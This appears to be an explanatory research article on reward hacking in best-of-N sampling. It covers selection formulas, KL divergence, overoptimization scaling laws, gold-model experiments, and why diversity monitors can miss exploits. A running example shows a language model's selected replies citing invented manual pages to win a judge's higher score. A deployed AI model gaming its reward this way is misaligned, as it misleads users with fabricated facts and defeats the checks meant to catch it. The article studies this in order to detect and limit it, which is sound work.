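# Reward hacking in best-of-N selection, and whether diversity monitoring can reveal it

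## How best-of-N selection works and how it can narrow onto a judge's mistake

Best-of-N selection gets better answers from a language model without further training. A program asks the model the same question N times, scores the answers with an automatic judge, and returns the one with the highest score. Engineers also call this rejection sampling or reranking. It can compete with much more complex methods. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Picking the best of 64 answers beat the version that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning.

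The judge is the weak point of best-of-N selection. It is rarely practical for a human to read 64 answers to every question, so a proxy score stands in for quality. Picking the highest of many scores tends to favor good answers, but also answers whose scores are too high.

Suppose a shop that sells kettles uses a language model to answer customers' emails, and a customer asks whether the lid can go in the dishwasher. The model (the *generator*) writes sixteen replies, which form the *candidate pool*. A second model (the *judge*) gives each reply a *judge score*, and the shop sends the reply with the highest score. The *winners* are the replies selected this way over a day's emails, or over many repeated runs on one email. The shop wants replies with high *true quality*, which here means being right about the lid. An employee could check this in the manual, but the judge doesn't have the manual.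 It scores replies higher when they cite a page number, because the replies with page numbers in its training examples were usually right.

The generator occasionally invents a page number. A reply that does this is an *exploit*, a kind of answer that the judge scores well above its true quality. The shop rarely sends an exploit if it draws one reply per email, but a pool of a thousand replies nearly always contains one, and the shop sends it because it scores highest. *Reward hacking* means gaining judge score through exploits while true quality stalls or falls. It can happen without anyone intending it, since drawing more replies changes neither the mixture of replies the generator writes nor the mistake the judge makes.

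Page numbers are only one possible exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists others that researchers have found in language models, including padding, flattery, deferential formatting and made-up chains of reasoning.

### The selection rule

For independent draws and scores without ties, the chance that a particular answer wins has an exact formula, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the generator scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. So y wins with probability

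F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The outcome of best-of-N selection depends only on the generator's probabilities and the judge's ranking, not on true quality. The judge's approval is therefore a poor check on the result. Beirami and colleagues show that the judge can prefer the winner to a fresh draw up to N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 98.5% at N = 64, and this figure rises with N whether the judge is right or wrong.

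Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the rule to a toy generator with five possible answers. The generator gives a worthless answer half the time and a very good one (true quality 0.9) 16% of the time. The answer the judge scores highest has a true quality of only 0.1 and turns up in 0.5% of draws. The judge also overrates a mediocre answer that turns up in 3.5% of draws. A single draw has an average true quality of 0.31. Selection raises this average to 0.68 at N = 8, but it then falls to 0.35 at N = 64 and 0.18 at N = 256, approaching 0.10 as N grows. The average judge score rises throughout.

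Definitions differ on when reward hacking starts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) places the start at the peak of true quality, after which quality falls while the judge score keeps rising. In Wahi's example, this happens right after N = 8. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts hacking only once true quality drops below the generator's unaided performance, which in the same example does not happen until N = 87. Between those two points, extra draws make the answers worse, but selection still beats no selection. The first definition suits someone choosing N, and the second suits someone deciding whether to use the judge at all. Neither covers an exploit that raises the score without changing true quality, which is why the definition above includes stalling.

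The earliest formal treatment, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022), uses a stricter definition, under which a score is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true quality. The paper proves that, over the full set of randomized policies, this holds only when the score or the true quality is constant. Practically every judge is therefore hackable in principle, but this is of little use to an engineer trying to predict what will happen with a particular judge at N = 64.

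### Why a few draws can help and many can hurt

In the kettle example, the exploit always wins. Real judges give right and wrong answers overlapping scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a comparison between the highest-scored correct answer in the pool and the highest-scored incorrect one. Drawing two answers instead of one helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For large N, the averages stop mattering, and the outcome depends on which group has more answers at the very top of the scale.

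If both groups have bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores, hacking needs two conditions. Correct answers must score higher on average, and incorrect answers must have the wider spread. The incorrect group catches up at roughly

N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

When the means are one point apart, N* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 260 if they differ by 0.3. Yano and colleagues offer N* as a rough scale for the crossover, not as the exact best N. Still, these figures show that the crossover depends heavily on the spread of the wrong answers' scores, which an ordinary accuracy test of a judge does not measure.

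The same reasoning allows for other shapes, so an imperfect judge does not necessarily lead to reward hacking. Yano et al. and Khalaf et al. both find four shapes: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, steady decline, and decline followed by improvement.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests how best-of-32 selection changes when a perfect checker is made less reliable. It uses 512 grade-school maths questions, each with 32 answers from a small model that is right 20.9% of the time. Selection with the intact checker reaches 77.2% accuracy. This falls to 53.1% when 10% of verdicts are flipped at random, and to 28.7% when 30% are flipped. A checker that looks only at format gets 21.3%, about the same as picking at random. Accuracy never fell below the starting 20.9% because these faults, unlike an exploit, gave wrong answers no systematic advantage.

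Wrong answers also make up a larger share of what the judge passes on hard prompts. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator gets a prompt right half the time, about 5% of the passed answers are wrong. If it gets the prompt right 2% of the time, 71% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern on mathematical reasoning by having human experts re-check answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts found that 28% of the passes were false where two attempts were enough to get both a pass and a failure, 35% where it took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight. Language models doing the same re-check found far fewer false passes (at most 24.4%, in the hardest group), so a second automatic judge would have understated the problem. These figures compare prompts of different difficulty,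 so they don't measure what happens on one prompt as N grows. For that case, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues that if the number of good candidates stays fixed, adding bad ones can only raise the chance that a bad one wins.

### KL divergence, and why a small value does not make selection safe

Researchers often use *KL divergence* to describe how hard a method has optimized. It measures how far the distribution of winners has moved from the generator's distribution. It is calculated as the average, over winners, of the logarithm of a ratio: the output's probability of winning divided by its probability in a single draw. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that selection left the distribution unchanged.

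For best-of-N the calculation is short. Replace each answer's score by its percentile u among the generator's answers, so that one draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is the largest of N such draws, which has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the winners' average of log(N·u^(N−1)), or log N plus (N − 1) times their average of log u. That last average is −1/N, which gives

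log N − (N − 1)/N.

This comes to 3.17 nats at N = 64 and 5.93 nats at N = 1,024. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers used as an exact value, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the pool hardly ever contains the same answer twice, as with long free text. With short answers it can be far too high. For example, a generator that gives two equally likely answers can move at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes.

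In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need an N of about 60,000 to go that far. Best-of-64 reaches only 3 nats, but this does not necessarily mean the risk of reward hacking is low.

But KL divergence measures how unusual the winners are for the generator, not how good they are. If the generator produces an answer from some set with probability w, and a system returns only answers from that set, in their usual proportions, the divergence is log(1/w). For an exploit that makes up 0.5% of the generator's answers, this is log 200, or 5.3 nats. So a system that returns only exploits still has a divergence below the ceiling for N = 1,024, and about half of OpenAI's 10 nats.

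Making an answer more common without letting it take over completely requires even less KL divergence from the original model. According to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, raising an answer's probability from a tiny value q to a small share α requires about α·log(α/q). By that formula, an answer that the generator gives once in a million draws can become one output in a hundred for about 0.09 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, some policies achieve arbitrarily high judge scores with KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and no more true quality than the original model.

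They also found reasons not to expect that extreme in current systems. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a penalty on KL divergence does work. The scores of the reward models they sampled looked mostly light-tailed, though they doubt that the errors are independent. They searched for adversarial text that a reward model would overrate. Mixing the best of it into 1% of a chat model's outputs would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, because the chat model would almost never write such text. The exploits that require little divergence are the ones a generator already writes from time to time, which are also the ones that best-of-N can find.

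Wahi shows that if the judge's error always lies within a range of width M, selection can change the average error by at most M·√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence in nats. At 2 nats this limit equals M, so the error could swing across its entire range. The ceiling on best-of-N's divergence passes 2 nats at N = 20. Below 2 nats the inequality does constrain the error, but a method with a smaller divergence is not necessarily less risky. In Wahi's counterexample, three answers are equally likely and equally worthless, and the judge overrates one of them. A policy with a divergence of 0.280 nats cuts the overrated answer's share to 15%, while a policy with a divergence of only 0.013 nats raises it to 40%.

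The divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a more general way and adds a bound of N − 1 − log N for the reverse divergence, from the generator to the winners. At N = 64, the reverse bound is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 for the usual one. The reverse divergence gives heavy weight to answers that the generator produces often and selection almost never keeps, so the usual figure makes the loss of variety look smaller.

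### Illustration: an exploit in one answer out of 200

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of the kettle shop's candidate replies cite an invented page, and that the judge always scores these above honest replies. An honest reply wins only if all N candidates are honest, which happens with probability 0.995^N, so the exploit's share of winners is 1 − 0.995^N. A proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that an answer with probability 3/N appears in the pool more than 95% of the time. This exploit has that probability when N = 600, so it would win more than 95% of the time.

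We can next sort the winners into types. We assume that the honest ones fall evenly into ten (a bare yes, a yes with washing advice, and so on) and that the invented pages form an eleventh. The *effective number of types* summarizes this mixture in one number. It equals e^H, where H = −Σ p·log p is the Shannon entropy and p is each type's share of the winners. Ten equal types give 10, a single type gives 1, and ten types with unequal shares give something in between. Ecologists use the same quantity to count species.

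| N | Exploits among winners | Effective number of types | Share of the largest type | Ceiling on KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10.2 | 10% | 0 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 11.0 | 9% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 27% | 9.6 | 27% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 72% | 3.4 | 72% | 4.55 |
| 1,024 | 99% | 1.05 | 99% | 5.93 |

The effective number rises at first, because the eleventh type is almost absent at N = 1 and the mixture becomes more even as that type grows towards an equal share. It peaks at about N = 19 and returns to its starting value near N = 50, so a monitor that compared N = 50 with N = 1 would report no change, even though 22% of the winners are already exploits. At N = 64, more than a quarter of the winners cite a page that does not exist, but the effective number is only 6% below its starting value. An alarm set for a 10% drop would not go off until N = 73, when 31% of the winners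 are exploits.

The share of the largest type is the better warning here because it nearly triples between N = 1 and N = 64. But it gives no warning at N = 16, where one reply in thirteen is an exploit and each honest type is still more common than the exploit type.

Both statistics depend on a sorting method that puts the exploit in its own type, and neither can distinguish a bad type from a good one. If the eleventh type were the only correct answer and the judge were right to prefer it, every figure in the table would be the same.

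### Four places to measure diversity

The table describes the winning answers. The same statistic computed on the candidate pool would be 10.2 for every N, apart from sampling noise. As Wahi notes, a single round of selection leaves the generator unchanged, so the pool's average composition does not depend on which answer the judge keeps. Pool statistics therefore cannot show the narrowing. Given enough answers, they can show what the judge has to choose from, but on average there is only one exploit in every three pools of 64.

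To measure what the table describes, someone can send the same email through the whole process many times and look at the winning replies. At N = 64, 200 runs require 12,800 candidate replies for one email. OpenAI's post describes a method that needs fewer replies to estimate the average true quality of winners. The method draws one batch of M answers, with M larger than N, ranks them by judge score, and considers every subset of size N at once. The answer ranked k-th from the bottom is the best of its subset with probability C(k−1, N−1)/C(M, N), where C counts combinations. Those probabilities work as weights for any average over winners, including the share that belongs to each type, so the same batch gives the whole curve up to N = M, though only for one prompt.

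A shop's logs would normally contain the winners across prompts, with one sent reply for each email. The variety among these replies partly reflects the variety among the emails. A thousand different emails can produce a thousand different replies even if, for each email, the same reply would win every time. But an exploit that looks alike everywhere, such as a habit of citing pages, may stand out only when winners are compared across prompts. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) calls this kind of variety cross-input diversity and measures it by counting distinct short word sequences in the outputs of models during training. Higher diversity went with better results early in training, but too much went with worse results, so a higher reading is not necessarily a good sign.

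The generator changes only if someone retrains it, for instance on the winning candidates. The candidate pool can then narrow too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares versions of a model from successive training stages, using a measure of distinct word sequences per prompt. None of these stages tests best-of-N alone. For summaries of news articles from the XSum collection, the measure falls from 1.09 in the base model to 0.99 after training on example answers, 0.77 after training on preferences and 0.72 in the final instruction-following model. On WildBench, a set of requests from real users, it barely changes, from 1.06 to 1.05. Measuring diversity on one kind of prompt can therefore miss a large loss on another.

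The loss of diversity can also spread between prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracks how many different final answers a model gives to questions during reinforcement learning. The number falls below the base model's even on questions the model has not yet solved, where no answer has earned a reward.

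## Experiments with an artificial true score: quality rises, then falls

By 2022, researchers had often seen answers get worse when they optimized too hard against a judge, but nobody had measured the effect carefully because human labels cost too much. Plotting true quality against N means comparing winners at many values of N, and each point needs many labels because the differences between neighbouring values are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a large model.

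### The gold model

A reward model is a language model with an extra output that scores an answer with a single number. Developers usually train it to predict which of two answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI's InstructGPT project had trained on human comparisons. They called it the *gold* model and defined true quality as its score.

The generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people. It generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then ran best-of-N selection with each judge and scored the winners with the gold model. N went up to 1,000 at first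 and later to 60,000, which would have been impractical with human labels.

The researchers normalized the gold scores so that single draws had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As N grew, the winners' average gold score rose and then fell, while their judge score kept rising.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter judge, the winner at N = 10 was "A sponge", with a judge score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 the winner was a description of a tornado, with a judge score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and on this one the gold score recovered at larger N. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

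### The 2022 law and its peak

For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, calculated from N with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. The coefficient α is the rate at which quality improves at the start, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. Both depend on the judge.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at the peak, where d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the maximum's position.) The gold score returns to zero at d = α/β, where d is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is four times its value there.

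The paper plots its fitted coefficients but doesn't give their values, so this example uses invented ones, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The true score then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to N ≈ 147.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
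| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Sixteen draws already achieve 90% of the possible gain, and drawing 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses only 5% of that gain. The peak's location is very sensitive to the coefficients. If β were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the peak would move to 6.25 nats, or N ≈ 1,400. So anyone who estimates the best N from noisy data could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but an error within that range would usually lose little of the gain.

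Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on data up to N = 1,000. The run with 60,000 draws came afterwards, so it tested the formula on new data, and the prediction held up well. They never found a satisfactory formula for the judge score.

Gao and colleagues think that the fall happens mostly because strong selection finds answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, a judge trained on data where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the judge doesn't explain the fall. If the judge score were the gold score plus independent bell-shaped noise, a fixed fraction of every gain in judge score would be real, and the gold score would never fall.

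### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

The same paper trained generators against the judges with reinforcement learning. Here the best fit was

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The slope is α − β − β log d, so this curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and the authors don't claim it holds there.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. Best-of-N stays close to the generator because its divergence grows only with log N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A divergence that was safe with one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe with the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against judge score instead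 of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The exact shape of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain than the rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a generator directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They measured quality as the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own, and this share also rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well.

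### Judge size, data and generator size

The true score peaked later and higher with larger judges. Gao and colleagues held the generator and the 90,000 comparisons fixed and found that β fell smoothly as the judge grew. Both best-of-N coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count, so results from small judges can help predict the peak for a larger one.

Training judges on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that two judges with the same error on test comparisons are equally robust to selection, whether they reached that error through size or more data.

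The generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, presumably because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between judge score and gold score was almost the same for both generators. The paper tested only these two sizes.

### The 2026 law

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the best gain that a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence that the selection method may use, the gain in true quality grows like

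√min{log M, K}.

The law comes from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smaller of two limits caps the gain in quality. First, a method with divergence K cannot gain more than σ√(2K), however much information it uses. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which only some fraction p is relevant to any one prompt. At most, the comparisons can identify the best of those roughly 2pM answers, whose quality is on average no more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a judge can come within a constant factor of this bound.

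The experiment was a larger version of the 2022 one. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter generator wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300,000 comparisons. The authors trained judges on anywhere from 600 comparisons to the full set, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each judge, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N up to 8,192.

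When they plotted these peaks against √(log M), a straight line fitted with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest judge, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 against √M and 0.571 against M. The returns to data therefore diminish very quickly. If the limit is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

The data clearly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but they do not clearly favour √(log M) over plain log M, despite the high R². Each line is fitted to only ten judges, and over this range of M, √(log M) is very nearly a straight-line function of log M. Plain log M therefore fitted the smallest judge almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and the authors found no significant difference between the two formulas there, though their test did favour the square root for both larger judges. When they repeated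 part of the experiment with noisy labels, which flipped about a third of the comparisons, the R² fell to around 0.95 or 0.96, and log M fitted the smallest judge slightly better.

The 2022 and 2026 laws give the early part of the curve the same shape. Since K = d², a gain that grows with √K is linear in d, like the α term in the 2022 law. The 2022 curve then bends down, while the 2026 curve goes flat because it describes the maximum possible gain and has no term for the damage done by selecting too hard. The 2022 law is more useful for choosing N with an existing judge, and the 2026 law is more useful for deciding whether to collect more comparisons.

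Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow in proportion to log M. In best-of-N, this means N can grow roughly as a power of M. But the right power depends on constants that nobody knows for a real judge, so this result doesn't give an actual value of N.

### A gold model is not a person

Researchers still use the gold-model design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, compares three judges with N up to 405. The standard judge scored its own winners higher than the other two judges scored theirs, but the gold model scored the standard judge's winners lowest.

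The weakness of this design is that any mistake the gold model makes counts as true quality. Suppose the kettle shop tested its judge this way, and the gold model also gave higher scores to replies with page numbers. The judge would learn this preference from the gold model's labels. As N increased, more of the selected replies would contain invented page numbers, but the gold score would rise and selection would appear to be working.

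In the published version of their paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) say that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates more as the judge gets closer in size to the gold model. They also note that different reward models tend to be correlated. Their gold model, judges and generator all came from the GPT-3 family. In the 2026 experiment, the gold model was built on Llama and the judges on Qwen3, which should reduce the errors they share from pretraining, though the judges still learn any quirks in the gold model's labels.

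The riddle is a small example of the problem. At N = 30,000 the judge chose an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55 and scored "A sponge", which most people would say is the right answer, at only 0.48.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, checked how much their gold scores depended on the choice of gold model. They averaged the scores of two gold models built on different model families. The two agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 pairs of answers, while three outside language models agreed with the average on 85% to 87%. The gold models' higher agreement may be partly because both come from the same series of reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2. These figures compare only models, so they do not show how often people would agree.

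Judges also overrated answers from generators in their own model family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than judges from other families did. Most of this bias was already present at N = 1, and it barely changed up to N = 256. This is mildly reassuring about the 2022 curves, because a constant bonus moves a curve up or down without changing where it peaks. But the bigger worry is that the judge and the gold model are related, which this result doesn't address.

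In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on votes for short stories on Reddit. It matched the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. They then trained generators with two kinds of judge, one that gives its verdict directly and one that reasons first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the direct judges led to higher peak scores from the gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons. A limited follow-up that replaced the gold model with a different learned judge was inconclusive, so Raychev and colleagues describe their ranking of the judges as conditional on the gold model they used.

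None of this casts much doubt on the finding that a judge's score can keep rising after another measure of quality has stopped. Quality doesn't always fall afterwards, though. When Wang and colleagues trained generators with reinforcement learning and a standard penalty on KL divergence, 41% to 66% of the final gain in judge score had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score levelled off and hardly dropped. This still counts as reward hacking, since true quality stalled. The location of the peak is less certain, because if a gold model shares errors with the judge, people would probably see quality start to fall at a smaller N than the curve suggests.

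### Neither study measured whether the winners became alike

Gao and colleagues report average scores for the winners, as do Aouad and colleagues, but neither paper reports a diversity statistic for them. The curves therefore show reward hacking, but not that selection narrowed onto one kind of answer. In the kettle shop, the average gold score could fall because every winning reply cites an invented page, or because each email's winner is wrong in its own way. Both cases could produce the same curve, but a monitor that looks for repetition might catch only the first.

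The 2022 authors did not look closely at the answers either. When Gao announced the paper online, as leogao, in a post titled *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reader asked whether the answers had changed noticeably under harder optimization. The reply pointed to the riddle and said they had not done much qualitative analysis. Another reader asked how much reinforcement learning reduces the entropy of a model's output, one measure of variety, but did not ask about best-of-N winners. The reply was that entropy typically falls roughly linearly during training, but that the data for these runs was not at hand.

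Wang and colleagues come closer to an answer for best-of-N, although they didn't measure diversity. They wrote eight rules that each remove one habit from an answer, such as formatting, repeated sentences, disclaimers, closing summaries or lists of resources, and leave the rest alone. They then scored the edited answers again to see how much of the unearned judge score disappeared. After reinforcement learning, the rules together removed 6% to 30% of it. In one pairing of generator and judge, the formatting rule alone removed 35%, but some of the other rules partly offset this. For best-of-N winners, with N up to 256, the formatting rule removed none of it and the rules together removed very little. So the judges were mostly overrating something other than these eight habits in those winners. It could have been a single habit that the rules don't cover, such as a confident tone, or many unrelated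 mistakes.

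## Softer selection and penalties for unusual answers

Best-of-N selection always picks the answer with the highest score. An engineer who cannot fix the judge can rely on that score less by drawing fewer answers, sometimes choosing an answer below the top, or lowering the scores of answers that the judge is likely to get wrong. The right setting for each option depends on how true quality changes as selection gets stronger.

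### Conditions for the four shapes

Khalaf and colleagues replace each judge score with its percentile u among the generator's answers, as in the KL divergence calculation above. Let r(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u. The winners' average true quality then depends only on N and the curve r. Khalaf and colleagues sort the four possible shapes by the slope of r at its two ends.

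| True quality as N grows | Slope of r at the lowest scores | Slope of r at the highest scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady improvement | upward or flat | upward or flat |
| Improvement, then decline (reward hacking) | upward | downward |
| Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") | downward | upward |
| Steady decline | downward or flat | downward or flat |

The winner's average percentile in the judge's ranking is N/(N + 1), so at large N the winner's quality depends on how answer quality changes near the top of that ranking. If answers get worse towards the very top, drawing enough of them will make the winners worse.

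The slope at the bottom is a weaker guide, since selection rarely keeps the lowest-ranked answers. Going from one draw to two changes the average true quality by exactly twice the covariance between u and r(u), which depends on the whole ranking. In the paper's toy example, true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it is flat at the bottom, peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. This would count as steady decline in the table, but the selected answers improve until N = 12.

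The theorem behind the table is also too broad. It states that the winners' average quality changes direction at most once as N grows, for any shape of r, provided true quality is bounded. Suppose the lowest 20% of the judge's ranking has a true quality of 0, the next 70% has 1, the next 9% has 0 again, and the top 1% has 5. The winners' average is 0.75 at N = 1, 0.87 at N = 2, 0.82 at N = 8 and 1.03 at N = 20, so it rises, falls and rises again. A kettle shop could see this if its judge overrated invented page numbers but gave its highest scores to a few replies that quoted the manual correctly. The four shapes cover every case in which r changes direction at most once.

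### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N draws the usual pool but picks the winner by a weighted lottery. If candidate i has judge score sᵢ, it wins with probability

exp(λsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λsⱼ),

where the sum runs over the N candidates. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, which amounts to drawing a single answer. As λ grows, the lottery approaches ordinary best-of-N.

The exponential weights come from maximizing a standard objective, the average judge score minus 1/λ times the KL divergence. The optimal distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales. Sampling from it directly would require summing over every possible answer, so soft best-of-N approximates it with N answers. The engineer must then choose both N and λ.

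Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, has only one. It draws a random number K from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates K + 1 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The average number of draws is μ + 1, and the winner's percentile has density

(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

When the scores are percentiles, this method comes very close to the ideal trade-off between judge score and KL divergence. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average judge score.

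Neither rule can distinguish an exploit from a good answer. In the kettle shop example, 0.5% of replies cite an invented page, and the judge ranks them all above the honest ones. If the shop uses soft best-of-N on percentiles with λ = 10, the exploit's share of winners levels off at about 5% as the pool grows, whereas under ordinary best-of-N it reaches 99% at N = 1,024. But the winners' average percentile also levels off, at 0.90. Ordinary best-of-9 has the same average percentile with an exploit share of 4.4%, and best-of-Poisson reaches it with about ten draws on average and an exploit share of 4.8%.

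In this example, softening the selection protects the shop if N is too large, but works no better than using a small N. A diversity monitor would not reveal the remaining exploits. The ten honest types would still be evenly spread, so the effective number of types would be about 10.9, slightly more than the 10.2 for unselected replies.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the rules in two experiments. In the first, a small model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers treated a reward model's scores as correct and built a faulty judge by reversing the ranking of the top 5% to 20% of summaries. They then measured how often the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one. With the top 5% reversed and N at about 50 or more, soft best-of-N with the best λ improved this measure by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N. Both methods used the same N, so part of the gain comes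 from tuning λ while leaving ordinary best-of-N untuned.

The second experiment used a gold model, as the 2022 study of overoptimization did, and trained small judges on that model's preferences. It covered 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When quality rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-N, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak without the fall. When a judge's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the judge.

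### How HedgeTune finds the stopping point

Choosing the setting well requires some knowledge of true quality. HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers, each with a judge score and a true-quality label.
2. Convert the judge scores to percentiles.
3. Write down how the chance of selecting each percentile changes as the setting increases. For best-of-N, the relative change at percentile u is 1/N + log u.
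4. Multiply these changes by the labels and average them over the winners. The result estimates how quickly true quality is rising or falling at that setting.
5. Search for the setting at which the estimate is zero. For best-of-N, round it to a whole number.

For best-of-N, the stopping point solves

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + N log u)u^(N−1) du = 0.

In the toy example with quality proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the winner's average quality peaks at N = √156, or about 12.5. On a scale where the best answers score 1, winners average 0.19 at N = 1, 0.68 at N = 12 and 0.37 at N = 64.

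The formula also shows which labels matter. The factor 1 + N log u is positive only above u = exp(−1/N), so the search compares answers above that percentile with those just below it. At N = 64, this threshold is the 98.4th percentile. If an employee labelled 1,000 of the kettle shop's replies at random, only about 16 would fall above it, and a few wrong or unlucky labels among those 16 could move the stopping point a long way. Labelling extra replies from the top of the judge's ranking would therefore help more than labelling extra typical ones.

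Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, using labels from a prompted language model or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. As with a gold model, this works only if the labelling model does not make the same mistakes as the judge.

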